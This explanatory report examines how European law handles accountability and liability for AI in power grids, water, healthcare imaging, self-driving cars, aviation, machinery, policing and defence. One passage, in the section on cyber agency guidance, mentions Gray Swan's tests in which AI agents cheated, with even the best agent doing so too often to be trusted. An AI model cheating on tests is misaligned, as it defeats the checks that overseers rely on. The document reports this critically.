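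The controller is better classed as high-risk, although its supplier could still argue that a power cut is only a loss of service. The draft's test is physical injury or damage, and its discussion of a tool for analysing traffic treats an effect on the availability of services as falling short of that. Under the draft, providers should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. But the grid's backup checked one substation at a time and did nothing on the night of the blackout, and a long power cut can kill someone who depends on a ventilator.

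If a separate demand forecast fed the controller, the Commission would assess the two as one system, so splitting the product up would not help the supplier.

Perhaps most importantly, the draft counts a system only if a government has identified the organisation using it as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The pump controller would then be high-risk at a large water company but perhaps not at a small one. The Act does not clearly require this identification. It uses the directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which covers any asset, network or system necessary for an essential service and does not mention identification.

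A supplier may also not know which of its customers are critical operators, because customers are not required to say so. The European Commission answers that suppliers can choose to meet the high-risk standard anyway, and that a critical operator can demand compliance in its contract without explaining why.

### Less publicity and faster reporting

The Act does not require deployers of high-risk infrastructure systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights, and providers register these systems at national level instead of in the EU's public database. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a public list of grid controllers would help attackers. The exemption from the rights assessment is harder to defend when a system decides whose water to cut off in a drought, because that choice may do the most harm to people who are ill or poor.

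A supplier that concludes its Annex III system poses no significant risk must register it in the EU database, and the Act makes no exception to this rule for infrastructure. Read literally, the Act therefore gives more publicity to infrastructure systems that suppliers consider harmless than to those they consider high-risk.

National authorities supervise all these systems. In most other sectors, the AI Office is the supervisor instead when the same company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, but the amendment excludes infrastructure from this rule, according to the Future of Life Institute's text.

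Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) repeats the Act's definition, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers have two days to report infrastructure disruption, according to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives the other deadlines as ten days where the system may have caused a death and 15 days in most other cases.

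If the towns get their power back the next morning, the blackout was serious but hardly "irreversible", so the two-day deadline might not apply, even though it seems designed for such events. The provider would then have ten days if someone may have died, or 15 if the blackout seriously damaged property.

The guidance would narrow the duty further. Where a sector already has an equivalent reporting duty, as under NIS2, providers would report only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. But the grid company files those reports to a cybersecurity authority, and the company may know little about the model. Its supplier is better placed to say whether the same controller is causing problems on other grids. If NIS2 does not cover a bad decision by a controller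 that has not been attacked, the final guidance should say that the supplier must still report it under the AI Act.

### What European operators use AI for

AI in European control rooms mostly advises. Operators have given it more power to act where a mistake is cheap and easy to undo.

| System | What it does | Advises or acts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4REALNET, an EU research project | Recommends ways to relieve overloaded power lines | Mostly advises, in simulation | Mainly test environments and evaluation methods |
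| GridOptions, TenneT, Netherlands | Suggests ways to reroute power | Advises | Operators can compare several plans |
| Cable failure prediction, E.ON, Germany | Picks medium-voltage cables for replacement | Advises | Company estimate in 2018 of up to 30% fewer outages |
| Predictive control of a water supply, Poznań, Poland | Forecasts demand and sets flow and pressure | Acts | Leakage down by about a fifth and energy use by more than a tenth |
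| Cell sleep, EE, UK | Switches off spare mobile capacity in quiet hours | Acts | Expected saving of up to 4.5 million kWh a year |
| 5G power saving, Vodafone and Ericsson, London | Puts radio equipment to sleep | Acts | Up to 33% less daily power use by 5G radios at selected sites |

AI4REALNET, which began in 2023, also covers railways and air traffic, and studies AI with more autonomy. It uses simulators, so it can test failures that no operator would risk on a live network, but it cannot show that control rooms using such an assistant have fewer outages.

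The Polish trial, which the engineer Martijn Bakker and colleagues described in 2014, is the most similar of these to the pump controller. The trial's software was much simpler than a modern learned model, and lower pressure should make bursts less likely. But a trial in one supply area provides little evidence about rare failures, for the same reason that 3,000 tests without a fault provide little evidence about one that occurs once a day.

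The mobile networks can let software act because their fallback is easy. If a crowd arrives, the equipment in sleep mode switches back on, and the layer that provides basic coverage stays on throughout. An overloaded power line leaves much less time to respond, and reconnecting several towns can take hours.

This caution may not last. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper about US infrastructure, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against its risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats they still struggle with. They also expect AI to replace some of the staff who could otherwise step in.

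Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI depends on electricity, water and telecommunications. A voltage controller that runs in a distant data centre could lose its connection during the blackout it was supposed to prevent. The grid company therefore needs a fallback at each substation that works without the network.

### What the cyber agencies advise

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical equipment such as pumps and switches. Three were European, from Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. The others came from the US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand.

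The firmest advice in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. It cites their unreliability, including their tendency to produce plausible but false answers.

The agencies see a place for some AI, such as small predictive models that run inside local controllers and spot anomalies or keep equipment in a known safe state. Language models typically belong further from the machinery, in business systems, perhaps working on data exported from the control network. AI capabilities have improved a great deal since the guidance appeared, but the advice still looks sound. Even the agent that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests did so far too often to be trusted with a safety decision that a grid makes thousands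 of times a day.

For other AI, the guidance asks operators to:

- consider first whether established technology would do the job;
- limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop;
- keep a fallback to conventional automation or manual control;
- send data out to the AI without giving it permanent access to the control network;
- train staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or their own senses;
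- keep the power to switch AI features off, and write the conditions into the contract.

The voltage controller does reasonably well on this list because it is not a language model and has a simple fallback. It does worse on human involvement because nobody approves its set-points. The agencies say "limit", which is weaker than "forbid", so the grid company would have to explain why the controller needs to change them without approval and what safeguards are in place.

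CISA also wants suppliers to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This could fill part of the gap in incident reporting. If one grid company discovered that the controller made neighbouring substations operate too differently from each other, the supplier would warn its other customers before they lost power too.

The guidance is not binding, but a court may treat it as evidence of what careful operators do. A company that let a language model change voltage settings in 2026 without separate safety equipment would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care.

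### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity. AI did not cause the blackout, but the dispute that followed is a warning. The parties could not agree on who was responsible for controlling the voltage, even though nobody had delegated that task to a learning system.

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of the flow in a grid that does no useful work. Lightly loaded lines tend to push the voltage up, and large power stations are supposed to absorb reactive power to bring it down. That day the voltage rose until generators began to disconnect, which pushed it up further and caused more of them to disconnect. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, described the blackout as the first of its kind in Europe.

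| Party | Its part in voltage control | The criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Red Eléctrica, the grid operator | Schedules enough power stations to control voltage | It did not replace a station that dropped out the evening before |
| Conventional power stations | Absorb reactive power as the rules require | Several absorbed less than they should have |
| Generators in general | Stay connected while the voltage is within set limits | Some seem to have disconnected too early |
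| CNMC, the regulator | Approves the rules on voltage control | The rules dated from 2000 and made little use of wind and solar plants |

The Spanish government's report of June 2025 criticised both the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and the generators. Red Eléctrica replied that its planning had been correct, and that there would have been no blackout if the conventional power stations had controlled voltage as required. The generators' trade association blamed Red Eléctrica for scheduling too few of those stations. That month the regulator approved rules that let renewable plants take a more active part in voltage control.

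ENTSO-E's expert panel found many interacting causes in its March 2026 final report on the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. The panel's task was to explain the blackout and prevent another, and it did not assess legal liability. This is sensible because engineers learn more when people speak freely, but someone seeking compensation cannot simply use the report in court as a finding of fault.

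A learned controller would have complicated the argument. Its supplier would have been a fifth party, which could have said that Red Eléctrica set the limits and that every set-point was within them. But a controller that logged its readings, requests and refusals could also have settled some of the factual disputes. The panel had difficulty obtaining data from some generating companies, which had an interest in what the data showed. A grid company that buys such a controller should therefore ensure that the logs are complete and that an investigator can get them without the supplier's consent.

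### Four claims after the regional blackout

Suppose the blackout on the invented regional grid happens in Germany in March 2029. The controller went on sale a year earlier, so the new product liability rules apply to it. The grid company had tested set-points for each substation separately, although competent operators were simulating whole networks by then. The power is off for nine hours, and four parties want compensation.

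| Claimant | Against the grid company | Against the controller's supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Patient injured when her ventilator stops | Fault liability, no cap | Strict product liability, no cap |
| Household with spoiled food | Presumed fault, up to €5,000 | Strict product liability, no cap |
| Factory, for ruined materials | Presumed fault, usually up to €5,000 | Fault, which the supplier has to disprove |
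| Factory, for lost production | Only for gross negligence or intent | Usually nothing |
| Neighbouring grid, for a damaged transformer | Contract, or fault liability | Fault, which the supplier has to disprove |

The patient in this example relies on a ventilator with a four-hour battery. The example is realistic. After the Iberian blackout, Spanish media reported the death of a woman in the Valencia region whose oxygen machine had lost power.

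German limits on a grid company's liability do not apply to injuries, so the injured woman can claim her whole loss from the company if it was careless. The missing network test is her best evidence of that. She can also claim from the controller's supplier without showing carelessness, if the controller was defective and the defect caused her injury. The supplier will say that the grid company chose the permitted ranges. She can answer that a controller is unsafe if it drives the voltages of two connected substations 6 kV apart, and that its designers should have expected customers to set limits one substation at a time.

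Both defendants may blame the people who arranged the patient's care. No grid operator guarantees an uninterrupted supply, and EU law requires a ventilator like hers to sound an alarm when its external power fails. If the alarm did not sound, she may have a claim against the ventilator's maker. If her home-care provider knew that the battery lasted only four hours and had no plan for a longer outage, the provider may share the liability.

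A German ordinance on low-voltage connections presumes that the grid company was negligent when a power interruption damages a customer's property. Unless the company was grossly negligent, each customer can recover at most €5,000, and nothing for a loss below €30. The ordinance also caps total compensation for each incident according to the size of the network.

If a grid operator supplies 300,000 households and each loses €150 worth of food in an outage, the losses come to €45 million. German law limits the operator's liability to €30 million for a network of that size, so each household receives €100. The software supplier has no such limit and could owe the full €45 million. The law therefore gives the grid operator more protection than it gives the software supplier, though the supplier's contract may let it recover some of the money.

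Few people would go to court over €150. EU law allows a qualified consumer organisation to bring one action for many people, which is probably the only realistic way to sue the supplier.

Existing strict liability for energy installations does not cover the food. Under the German Liability Act, the owner of a power line must pay for harm caused by the effects of electricity, regardless of fault, but the Act is usually read as excluding harm caused by an outage. If the overloaded line had sagged and set fire to parked cars, their owners could have claimed up to €300,000 in total under the Act. The limit for injuries is €600,000 per person. The Act also covers water mains, but likewise excludes harm caused by a loss of water supply.

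A voltage surge would change the household's position again. The Liability Act excludes damage to appliances that use the electricity, but the German court that treated electricity as a product in 2014 held the grid operator liable for such damage. A family whose freezer burns out therefore has a strict liability claim against its grid operator, while a family whose freezer only thaws has to rely on fault, even if the same controller caused both losses.

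In an outage, a glassworks loses a furnace load worth €200,000 and then €300,000 of production while it restarts. A large plant is usually connected at a higher voltage than a house, so its contract sets the limits on the grid company's liability, often copying the household limits. Under those limits, the glassworks could recover €5,000 for the ruined glass if the grid company was merely careless. If the company was grossly negligent, the €5,000 limit on property damage no longer applies, but compensation for purely financial loss is still capped at €5,000.

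The product directive does not cover businesses, so the factory needs a fault claim against the supplier. German courts have made such claims easier since a 1968 case about a contaminated chicken vaccine, by requiring a manufacturer whose defective product has caused damage to prove that it was not at fault. If the factory can prove the defect, it could therefore recover the €200,000 from the supplier, but probably not the lost production.

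English courts make a similar distinction. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), a contractor's careless digging cut the power cable to a factory that was melting metal. The Court of Appeal awarded the factory the value of the damaged melt and the profit on it, but nothing for four more melts that the power cut prevented. Lord Denning thought that people mostly put up with power cuts, and that spreading such losses widely was better than placing them all on one defendant. This is a fair reason to limit claims against a contractor, but a weaker one for a company that chose to let a region's grid run on an untested combination of set-points and could have insured against the result.

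The blackout damages a neighbouring grid company's transformer and forces that company to buy expensive replacement power. The neighbour can claim for the transformer if the first company was careless, because this is ordinary property damage and the liability limits on customers' claims do not apply between grid companies. EU rules on system operation require connected operators to coordinate on voltage, and breaking them would be good evidence of carelessness. The replacement power is a purely financial loss, which the neighbour can generally recover only if the contract between the companies provides for it.

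A neighbouring operator's customers can sue the company that caused the blackout. The German ordinance caps the company's total liability to them at three times its usual limit, or €90 million here. This helps them because their own operator did nothing wrong, but they must first find out where the blackout started.

For small losses, fixed payments work better than any of these claims. English water companies owe customers set amounts for unplanned interruptions, with exceptions for events such as severe weather. The government roughly doubled these amounts in 2025. Customers of German telecoms companies can claim €5 a day, or 10% of their monthly fee if that is more, from the third day of a complete outage, and twice as much from the fifth. Customers in both countries can claim without proving carelessness or finding out whether an AI system was involved. The sums are too small to compensate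 a patient or a factory, but they give the operator a reason to restore service quickly.

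## Healthcare, transport, policing and defence: how the rules differ

European sectors differ in who must check an AI system's work and who is accountable if nobody does, and the law settles these questions mostly through institutions that are older than AI. Failures are also harder to notice in some sectors than in others. A household that loses power notices at once and knows which company to call, whereas a patient whose chest X-ray was wrongly reported as normal by a computer may not find out until a year later, when a tumour has grown, and may never learn that no doctor looked at the scan.

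### X-rays that no doctor reads

Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, describes its ChestLink software as the first fully autonomous medical imaging product with a CE mark. If ChestLink is highly confident that a chest X-ray shows no signs of disease, it writes the final report and no radiologist sees the image. Every other scan goes to a radiologist. This form of abstention is cautious because the software never diagnoses anyone, so its only dangerous mistake is to clear an abnormal scan.

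Hospitals introduce the software in three stages. It first reads a few years of old scans, which shows how many it could have reported alone and where it would have been wrong. It then runs in the background while radiologists report as usual, and staff from Oxipit and the hospital examine cases where the software and the radiologists disagree. In the third stage, it sends out its own reports, with regular audits.

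*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes a detailed Danish test in which researchers compared AI software's readings of 1,529 hospital patients' chest X-rays with those of specialist radiologists. The software cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all the X-rays in the test. It also cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, including one of the 617 that the specialists considered critical.

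The software missed only ten of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, but a hospital would have sent out just 130 of its reports, so one in 13 would have been wrong. That error rate depends heavily on who is having the X-ray. Nearly three-quarters of these patients had an abnormality. If only 5% did, as might happen at routine check-ups, about one report in 600 would be wrong.

The hospitals' own radiologists found only 72% of the abnormal scans, but that figure is not directly comparable with ChestLink's, because the software did not clear 309 normal scans, about seven in ten. A radiologist who flagged that many healthy patients would also miss very little. The software's one critical miss is perhaps more reassuring. It was a pneumonia so faint that the original hospital report had also listed the scan as normal, according to *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* (2023), a news item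 from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

Three other studies report lower miss rates or few serious misses, though two of the accounts come from the manufacturer, Oxipit. Its *ChestLink autonomous AI application clinical performance* covers primary care in Finland, and its *Transforming radiology workflows* covers Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands. *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study in Birmingham.

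| Study | Abnormal scans wrongly cleared | Scans correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.9% | 28% of normal scans |
| Finland | 0.2% | 36% of normal scans |
| Leiden | 0.1% | 15 to 20% of all scans |
| Birmingham | 426 scans, 15 of them clinically significant | 26.5% of normal scans |

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of such tools, including the Danish one, and concluded that they are ready for clinical use. The tools caught 97.8% of abnormal scans on average, but results varied widely, and one tool that handled 99.8% of scans by itself missed a third of the abnormal ones. Only two of the studies followed patients forward in time, the reviewers rated five as having a high risk of bias, and the best large result came from their own earlier work. That conclusion therefore seems too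 strong for the whole class of tools, though it may be right for a cautious one used on mostly healthy people.

### Who answers when nobody signs the report

The CE mark lets Oxipit sell ChestLink. National rules on medical practice and payment determine whether a hospital may let it report alone, and they differ:

- In the UK, radiation protection rules require a human to sign every report, so autonomous reporting is illegal, according to Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*.
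- In Leiden, a physician must validate each result before it reaches the patient. Oxipit attributes this partly to the AI Act, but the Act's oversight rules do not yet apply and do not demand a signature on every output.
- At a public clinic in Lithuania, ChestLink reports about 80% of the scans from occupational health checks, and the examining doctor can proceed without waiting for a radiologist. Payment rules still require radiologists to sign all reports, as Oxipit's *Embracing AI for efficient chest X-ray reporting and quality assurance* acknowledges.

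A radiologist who signs a report is responsible for it, even if the software gave her little reason to look closely. The manufacturer is responsible for the device, and the hospital for choosing it and using it on suitable patients. If no radiologist signs, none is responsible for the report, and Nash and colleagues found no established framework for who then answers for an error. The instructions for such tools usually make the professional who uses them responsible for every resulting decision, which makes little sense if no professional sees the scan.

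The hospital seems the right body to hold accountable first. It decided whose scans the software would clear, and an English hospital may in any case owe its patients a duty it cannot delegate. The doctor who ordered the X-ray also keeps a duty, because a lifelong smoker who is coughing and losing weight may need a CT scan even if the X-ray really is normal.

A hospital that removes the radiologist can no longer find mistakes in the usual way, by comparing one reader's reports with another's. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample of cleared scans, which is sensible but slow to reveal errors. Leiden takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year. If ChestLink cleared a fifth of them and made a clinically significant error in 0.15% of those, roughly the Birmingham rate, there would be about seven such errors a year. Radiologists who re-read 5% of the cleared scans would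 find none of the seven in about 70% of years. Even if the error rate tripled, they would find no errors in more than a third of years. The hospital therefore also has to trace cleared patients who come back ill.

ChestLink currently falls under medical device law, in the second highest of four risk classes, so a notified body has to assess it. From August 2028, the AI Act will also apply directly. According to the industry association MedTech Europe, the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into device law, but the Council, which represents national governments, prevailed. *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, from Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, says that one integrated assessment will cover both laws and that developers would have faced the same requirements either way. Parliament and the Council may revisit the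 question, because legislators are revising device law and Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

### Britain names a company that answers for the driving

British law specifies in advance who is responsible for a car when no person is in control. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires every authorised self-driving vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the Act's self-driving test. The company must be reputable, financially sound and competent to do the job, and it will be listed in a public register.

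To pass the test, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching it in order to step in. The transport secretary must write safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall. The phrase comes almost unchanged from the British offence of careless driving. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

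No manufacturer can show by driving alone that its self-driving car is no deadlier than average. Britain has roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle miles, so the car would have to cover some 600 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. The authorities therefore have to rely largely on other evidence.

Each authorisation also specifies where and in what circumstances the car may drive itself. The transport secretary can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the car commits a traffic offence or no longer passes the test in every place it is allowed to drive. The company therefore has to act if a city changes its junctions and an unmodified car can no longer cope, a problem that the AI Act leaves to monitoring.

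A person in the driving seat must take over when the car signals her to. Under the Act, the car must give her enough time to prepare, keep driving safely in the meantime, and deal safely with the situation if she does not respond. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that she is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. If there is no such person, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey. Most of this is still to come, since the government aims to have the scheme fully working in 2027, according to a September 2026 summary by Carrilho.

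### The German and UN approaches

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021, and it divides responsibility for them among several parties. The federal vehicle authority approves the vehicle, and a regional authority approves the area where it may operate. The manufacturer must assess the risks and show that the vehicle is secure against hackers. The keeper, usually the owner, must maintain the vehicle and arrange for a technical supervisor, a qualified person who can switch it off remotely and approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes.

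The supervisor does not have to steer the vehicle or watch it continuously. If she does not reply, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop. These duties are realistic for one person, but the rules leave a small bus company, as keeper, responsible for a vehicle whose software it cannot examine. The British arrangement instead gives the regulator one well-informed company to question.

Older UN rules, which both countries use, prescribe what a car must do in particular situations, such as when another car cuts in on a motorway. Because no list could cover every situation in city driving, a UN working party in Geneva agreed a different kind of text in January 2026 and sent it to the main UN forum on vehicle rules. Under this text, the manufacturer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk where it is meant to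 drive. Authorities examine the argument and test some of its claims on tracks and public roads. They also audit the manufacturer's safety management, meaning how it finds hazards, controls changes and learns from incidents. After the sale, the manufacturer must keep monitoring its vehicles and report problems.

An audit of management alone would repeat the weakness of the breast implant inspections, which never checked what was inside the implants. The safety case and the road tests are meant to prevent this, but they still depend on the authority having engineers who can recognise a weak argument even when it is well written.

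### Insurers pay first and recover later

Suppose a car that is driving itself in Leeds hits a cyclist and causes injuries worth £80,000 in damages. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer must pay. The cyclist has to prove that the car caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. If she was a quarter to blame, she receives £60,000.

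The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer. This may be difficult, because Britain's product liability rules are poorly suited to software updates and the insurer may have to prove negligence instead. If the insurer cannot recover the money, policyholders pay through their premiums. An owner who knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update may also have to repay the insurer.

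German law reaches a similar result by holding the vehicle's keeper strictly liable. When a vehicle drives itself, the keeper is liable for up to €10 million for injuries and €2 million for property damage, twice the usual limits. The keeper's compulsory insurance pays, and the injured person can claim directly from the insurer.

This is close to the arrangement that would best suit infrastructure, and it already exists on the roads. Drivers have had to carry insurance for generations, most accidents are small, and an insurer with thousands of claims can afford a legal dispute with a car manufacturer that a cyclist could not. According to CMS, Britain's transport secretary will also be able to order a company that breaks its obligations to compensate road users, even for "inconvenience" or "annoyance".

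### Aviation ties autonomy to proof

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into three levels according to how much authority people keep.

| Level | What the AI does | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provides information or suggests what to do | The pilot or controller |
| 2 | Works with a person and carries out some decisions | The person directs or supervises |
| 3 | Decides and acts largely unsupervised | Mostly the system |

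EASA's 2024 guidance covers only the first two levels. EASA expects more evidence at the higher level and for uses where a failure would be worse. A tool that suggests a fuel-saving route needs much less evidence than one that helps land the aircraft. For the more demanding uses, a developer has to justify its training data and how the model learned, and show that the model works across the conditions it will meet and that crews can understand and work with it. In November 2025 EASA proposed turning this approach into formal specifications.

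The guidance also applies only to models that the developer freezes before approval, which excludes systems that keep learning in flight. EASA has thus avoided the situation that Middleton and colleagues described, in which people must trust a machine because it changes after release. Freezing the model means improvements arrive slowly, which airlines have long accepted for other equipment.

Under an international convention, an airline must compensate injured passengers without proof of fault, up to about 150,000 special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account) each. Above that limit, it is liable unless it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else alone was to blame. An airline that pays can seek to recover the money from the manufacturer.

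### The 2026 change for machinery

The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to the products in Section A of its Annex I, such as medical devices. Aircraft and cars are in Section B, whose products the Act largely leaves to sector law. The EU's July 2026 amendment extended the list of aviation rules in which the Commission must take the AI requirements into account.

The same amendment moved machinery, such as factory robots and forklift trucks, from Section A to Section B. The official reasons are that the AI Act and machinery law might overlap and that the sector needed simpler rules. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, published by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, predicts that manufacturers will no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The Commission must add requirements to machinery law that reflect the Act's rules on areas such as data, human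 oversight, robustness, logs, monitoring and incident reports, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

The European Trade Union Confederation objects to simplifying AI rules at the expense of workers' safety. Writing on its behalf in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a hypothetical forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, leaving no record of why.

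| Question | Official position | Trade union position |
|---|---|---|
| Why move machinery? | To avoid overlap between two laws | The AI Act could already prevent duplication |
| Will protection fall? | The new rules must be consistent with the AI Act | Nobody knows yet how each safeguard will carry over |
| What applies meanwhile? | Manufacturers can use AI Act standards | Standards cannot create rights that the law does not |

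Ståhl and Romani's complaint about a two-year gap is weaker than it looks, because under the amended Act the high-risk duties for machinery would not have applied before 2 August 2028 anyway. The new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires outside assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, and a record of their safety decisions, although Ståhl and Romani say that machinery law has no equivalent obligations specific to AI. A manufacturer might argue that a model it froze before sale does not "evolve", so the forklift's brake could still fall outside these rules.

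The unions' point about what will carry over is stronger, because the amendment's list of the parts of the AI Act that the new machinery rules must reflect omits the duties of deployers. These include employers' duty to tell workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI at work. Other workplace law partly overlaps with this duty, but the Commission could usefully say how much.

### Policing: high-risk, with exceptions

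The AI Act treats many police uses of AI as high-risk because of their effect on rights. A mistake by police software may lead to someone spending a night in a cell, even if it injures nobody. The high-risk uses include assessing the reliability of evidence, assessing the risk that someone will offend, and profiling people during an investigation. From December 2027, police forces will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such systems, and a person subject to a decision based on one will generally be able to ask for an explanation.

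The prohibitions already apply. Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile or personality traits. They also may not use live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious cases. Each use needs a basis in national law and approval from a court or independent authority. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours.

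Suppose cameras scan 100,000 faces at a station, five of which belong to wanted people. If the system recognises four of them and wrongly flags one innocent face in 10,000, it produces 14 alerts, ten of them wrong. An officer who treats an alert as an identification will mostly stop the wrong people.

Other exceptions reduce scrutiny of the police. They register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database, and in an emergency they can start using such a system before the authority has approved it. Some secrecy is necessary so that suspects do not learn how police look for them, but people cannot challenge a system they do not know about. *AI Omnibus deal*, by the digital rights network EDRi, adds that the 2026 amendment reduces what providers have to publish when they decide that a system is not high-risk. Providers cannot claim this exemption from high-risk status for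 systems that profile people.

The UK has no equivalent Act, so its courts have played a larger part in setting the rules. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. Officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and the force had not properly checked whether the software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities. The supplier had kept its training data confidential. The court understood the commercial reason for this, but held that the force still had its own duty to check.

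### Defence: outside the Act

The AI Act does not apply to systems that companies supply, or armed forces use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, not the user. If an army lends its drone software to the police to search for a missing child, the Act applies to that use. The exclusion exists partly because EU treaties leave national security to governments, and partly because international humanitarian law already governs the use of force.

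International humanitarian law requires states that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions to review whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. Commanders can be criminally responsible for attacks they order, and for crimes by their subordinates that they should have prevented. The rule on subordinates fits autonomous weapons badly, because a machine cannot commit a crime. Responsibility for ordering an attack is easier to apply, since somebody decides to deploy the weapon and sets its limits. Since 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence's internal rules have also required senior officers or officials to take responsibility for AI in their part of the organisation.

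Victims of military action may have nobody to sue. In 2009 a German officer in Afghanistan ordered an airstrike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz, killing many civilians. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected claims by relatives, holding that the state's ordinary liability for its officials does not extend to combat abroad. English courts also do not allow negligence claims over decisions made in battle. But in 2013 the UK Supreme Court allowed soldiers and their families to pursue claims about equipment and training that the Ministry of Defence had arranged beforehand. A soldier injured by a badly tested AI system might bring a similar claim, since the ministry would have bought the system long before the fighting.

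Defence is the sector where outsiders can check the least about what an AI system does, because the government buys the system, approves it, uses it and decides how much to disclose. It is also the sector Middleton and colleagues used as their example of necessary trust.

### Who approves, monitors, answers and pays

Much of the variation comes from how each sector handled accountability before AI. Medicine had licensed professionals who sign their work, road transport had compulsory insurance, and aviation had a regulator that approves every type of aircraft. Policing had courts that review how police use their powers, while armed forces mostly answered to their own governments. The rules also depend heavily on how easily victims can see what happened. Healthcare needs more active monitoring than road transport because a patient cannot see that an AI system missed a shadow on a scan, whereas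 a cyclist can see the car that hit her.

| Sector | Who approves | Who monitors in use | Who answers | Who pays the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and water | Usually the supplier itself | Operator and supplier | Operator, to its regulator | Operator or supplier, sometimes up to a cap |
| Healthcare | Notified body, for devices like ChestLink | Manufacturer and hospital | Radiologist who signs; otherwise probably the hospital | Hospital or radiologist, or the manufacturer for a defect |
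| Cars in Britain | Transport secretary | Self-driving entity and any licensed operator | The same companies | Motor insurer first |
| Cars in Germany | Federal and regional authorities | Manufacturer, keeper and technical supervisor | Each for its own duties | Keeper's insurer first |
| Aviation | EASA, for aircraft designs | Manufacturer, airline and authorities | Manufacturer and airline | Airline first, for passengers |
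| Machinery | Manufacturer, or a notified body for some learning safety components | Manufacturer and employer | Manufacturer and employer | Often workplace accident insurance first |
| Policing | Usually the provider itself | Police force and data protection authority | Police force, to the courts | Police force or state |
| Defence | Defence ministry | Armed forces | Commanders and the state | The state, if anyone |
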